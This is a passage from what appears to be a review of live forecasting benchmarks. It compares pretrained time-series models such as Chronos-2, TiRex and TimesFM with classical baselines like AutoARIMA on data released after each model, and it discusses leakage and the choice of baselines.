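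| Moving average | 5,089 | 609 | 1.431 |

On the usual chess rating scale, Chronos-2's 367-point lead over seasonal naive means it would win about 89% of their rounds. The four newest models are too close to separate. The platform's confidence intervals are about 90 points on either side, and they probably understate the uncertainty because the group computes them by shuffling the order of the rounds. This captures how much a rating depends on that order but not how much it might change in another year.

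The group reconstructed the 2025 standings by running the models afterward on past data. Each model entered only from its release date, so none could have trained on its test values. The archive of forecasts that participants submitted in advance starts with the first quarter of 2026.

The staggered entry also makes the MASE column misleading. Chronos-2's average covers only the rounds after mid-October, while Chronos-Bolt's covers the whole year. Chronos-Bolt can be compared directly with seasonal naive, and its error is 26% lower. The lead varies a great deal with the type of series:

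| Series | Chronos-Bolt's error against seasonal naive, one day ahead | Three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SMARD load | 60% lower | 64% lower |
| SMARD generation | 25% lower | 4% lower |
| SMARD prices | 20% lower | 25% lower |
| American load | 20% lower | 20% lower |
| American generation | 27% lower | 14% lower |
| American prices | 28% lower | 22% lower |

The group left out coal and gas generation, which is zero for long periods and then jumps, because every model forecast it badly without covariates.

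TS-Arena's main weakness is its choice of baselines. Its *Models* page lists only four statistical entrants: the three in the standings and a rule that repeats the latest value. None of them estimates a model. On German prices, Hornek and colleagues found that Chronos-Bolt had a similar lead over a forecast that repeats the previous day's prices, but MSTL did slightly better than Chronos-Bolt. TS-Arena therefore gives good evidence that the pretrained models beat simple rules on new energy data, but no evidence on whether they beat AutoARIMA or MSTL.

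A researcher could fill this gap without waiting for new data, because the archive contains the input, the outcome and every model's forecast for each round. A classical method uses only the input, so running it on old rounds carries no risk of leakage. Under TS-Arena's *Backtesting Archive* guidelines, the result would count as self-reported.

### Other tests on data from after a model's release

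*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a live benchmark that includes ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Its streams include weather, PM2.5, river flow, bicycle hire and financial prices. The main results cover ten streams in June 2026. The table gives the average rank of each of the twelve methods, where 1 is best.

| Method | Rank on squared error | Rank on CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
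| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 7.10 | 3.90 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Exponential smoothing | 8.00 | 9.45 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.00 |

All five pretrained models rank ahead of ARIMA on squared error, though Chronos-Bolt is only just ahead. TimesFM-2.5 ranks behind ARIMA on CRPS. Wen and colleagues conclude that models that do well on fixed benchmarks perform poorly on changing data.

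A scoring problem is at least as likely an explanation. Their system treats a model that returns only a point forecast as if it were certain of that forecast, and TimesFM-2.5 produces quantiles only through an optional component. TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-2, TiRex and a fourth model also took turns in first place in the weekly CRPS rankings for July, and a lasting weakness would not disappear within weeks. Ranks do not show how large the pretrained models' lead is.

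Nicolaysen's study of carbon intensity in the Nordic power grid has a stricter design. He timestamped the design and the analysis code before producing any forecasts with the pretrained models. He tested the models on 2025 data, which may have been in their training data, and on 14 forecast origins from 16 October 2026, the day after Mistral released Timestral. Chronos-2's average percentage error was 1.17 points below seasonal ARIMA's in 2025 and 0.84 points below it in October 2026. The largest Timestral model's error was 1.35 points below seasonal ARIMA's in 2025 and 1.33 points below it in October 2026.

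Before seeing any results, Nicolaysen calculated that with 14 origins he could reliably detect only a difference of about 3 points or more. He therefore reports the October comparison as "not determined", although the pretrained models had the lower error in every case. Their quantile forecasts were also 21–24% better than seasonal ARIMA's on CRPS. The October data also have problems in two of the nine price zones, because the carbon intensity never changed in one and Nicolaysen had to fill in more than half of the hours in the other.

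Ebrahim and colleagues ran the only one of these tests that included a full set of automatic classical methods. They forecast 101 monthly series on the US economy, such as interest rates, for January 2025 to June 2026, using data from the previous 20 years.

| Method | Mean MASE |
|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.540 |
| TiRex | 0.556 |
| Combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.556 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 |

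The differences are not statistically significant, and the only method TimesFM-3 significantly outperformed was seasonal naive. A few series worsened its average because it extended recent movements too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. Its median MASE of 0.426 is close to AutoARIMA's 0.411.

TiRex and Chronos-2 appeared during the test period, so Ebrahim and colleagues also scored forecasts for only the months from November 2025. AutoARIMA again came first, with 0.722 against 0.857 for TimesFM-3. This test was added after the main study and has a single forecast origin for series that tend to move together. The models may also have trained on the earlier part of these series, but that could only have improved their scores, so it strengthens the finding that they did not beat AutoARIMA.

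None of these tests includes sales. Impermanent, another live benchmark, tests forecasts of activity on the software platform GitHub. For retail, the closest substitutes are tests on private records, such as those from the Linz bakery.

### Does the lead shrink on new data?

The table compares the pretrained models' errors on older public data with their errors on data from after their release. The exception is the first few months of the economic data, which came before TiRex's release.

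| Comparison | Older public data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 against seasonal ARIMA, carbon intensity | 15% lower (2025) | 9% lower (October 2026) |
| Largest Timestral against seasonal ARIMA, carbon intensity | 18% lower (2025) | 14% lower (October 2026) |
| TiRex against AutoARIMA, monthly series | 2% lower (M4) | 3% higher (US economy) |
| TimesFM-3 against AutoARIMA, monthly series | 1% lower (M4) | 12% higher (US economy) |
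| Chronos-Bolt against seasonal naive | 27% lower (fev-bench) | 26% lower (TS-Arena) |

The pretrained models did slightly or clearly worse on the later data in every row, as one would expect if leakage had inflated the older scores. But only the carbon-intensity rows compare the same series, and Nicolaysen's check for contamination found no significant change in the lead. The monthly rows compare different kinds of business and economic series, and a few interest-rate forecasts account for much of TimesFM-3's deficit.

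The pretrained models also consistently beat AutoETS by 11–13% on MASE in Air Quality Arena, whose maintainers found almost no overlap with the models' training data. Leakage therefore cannot explain the whole advantage. In these comparisons, the lead shrinks more when the baseline changes from seasonal naive to AutoARIMA or seasonal ARIMA than when the data changes from old to new.
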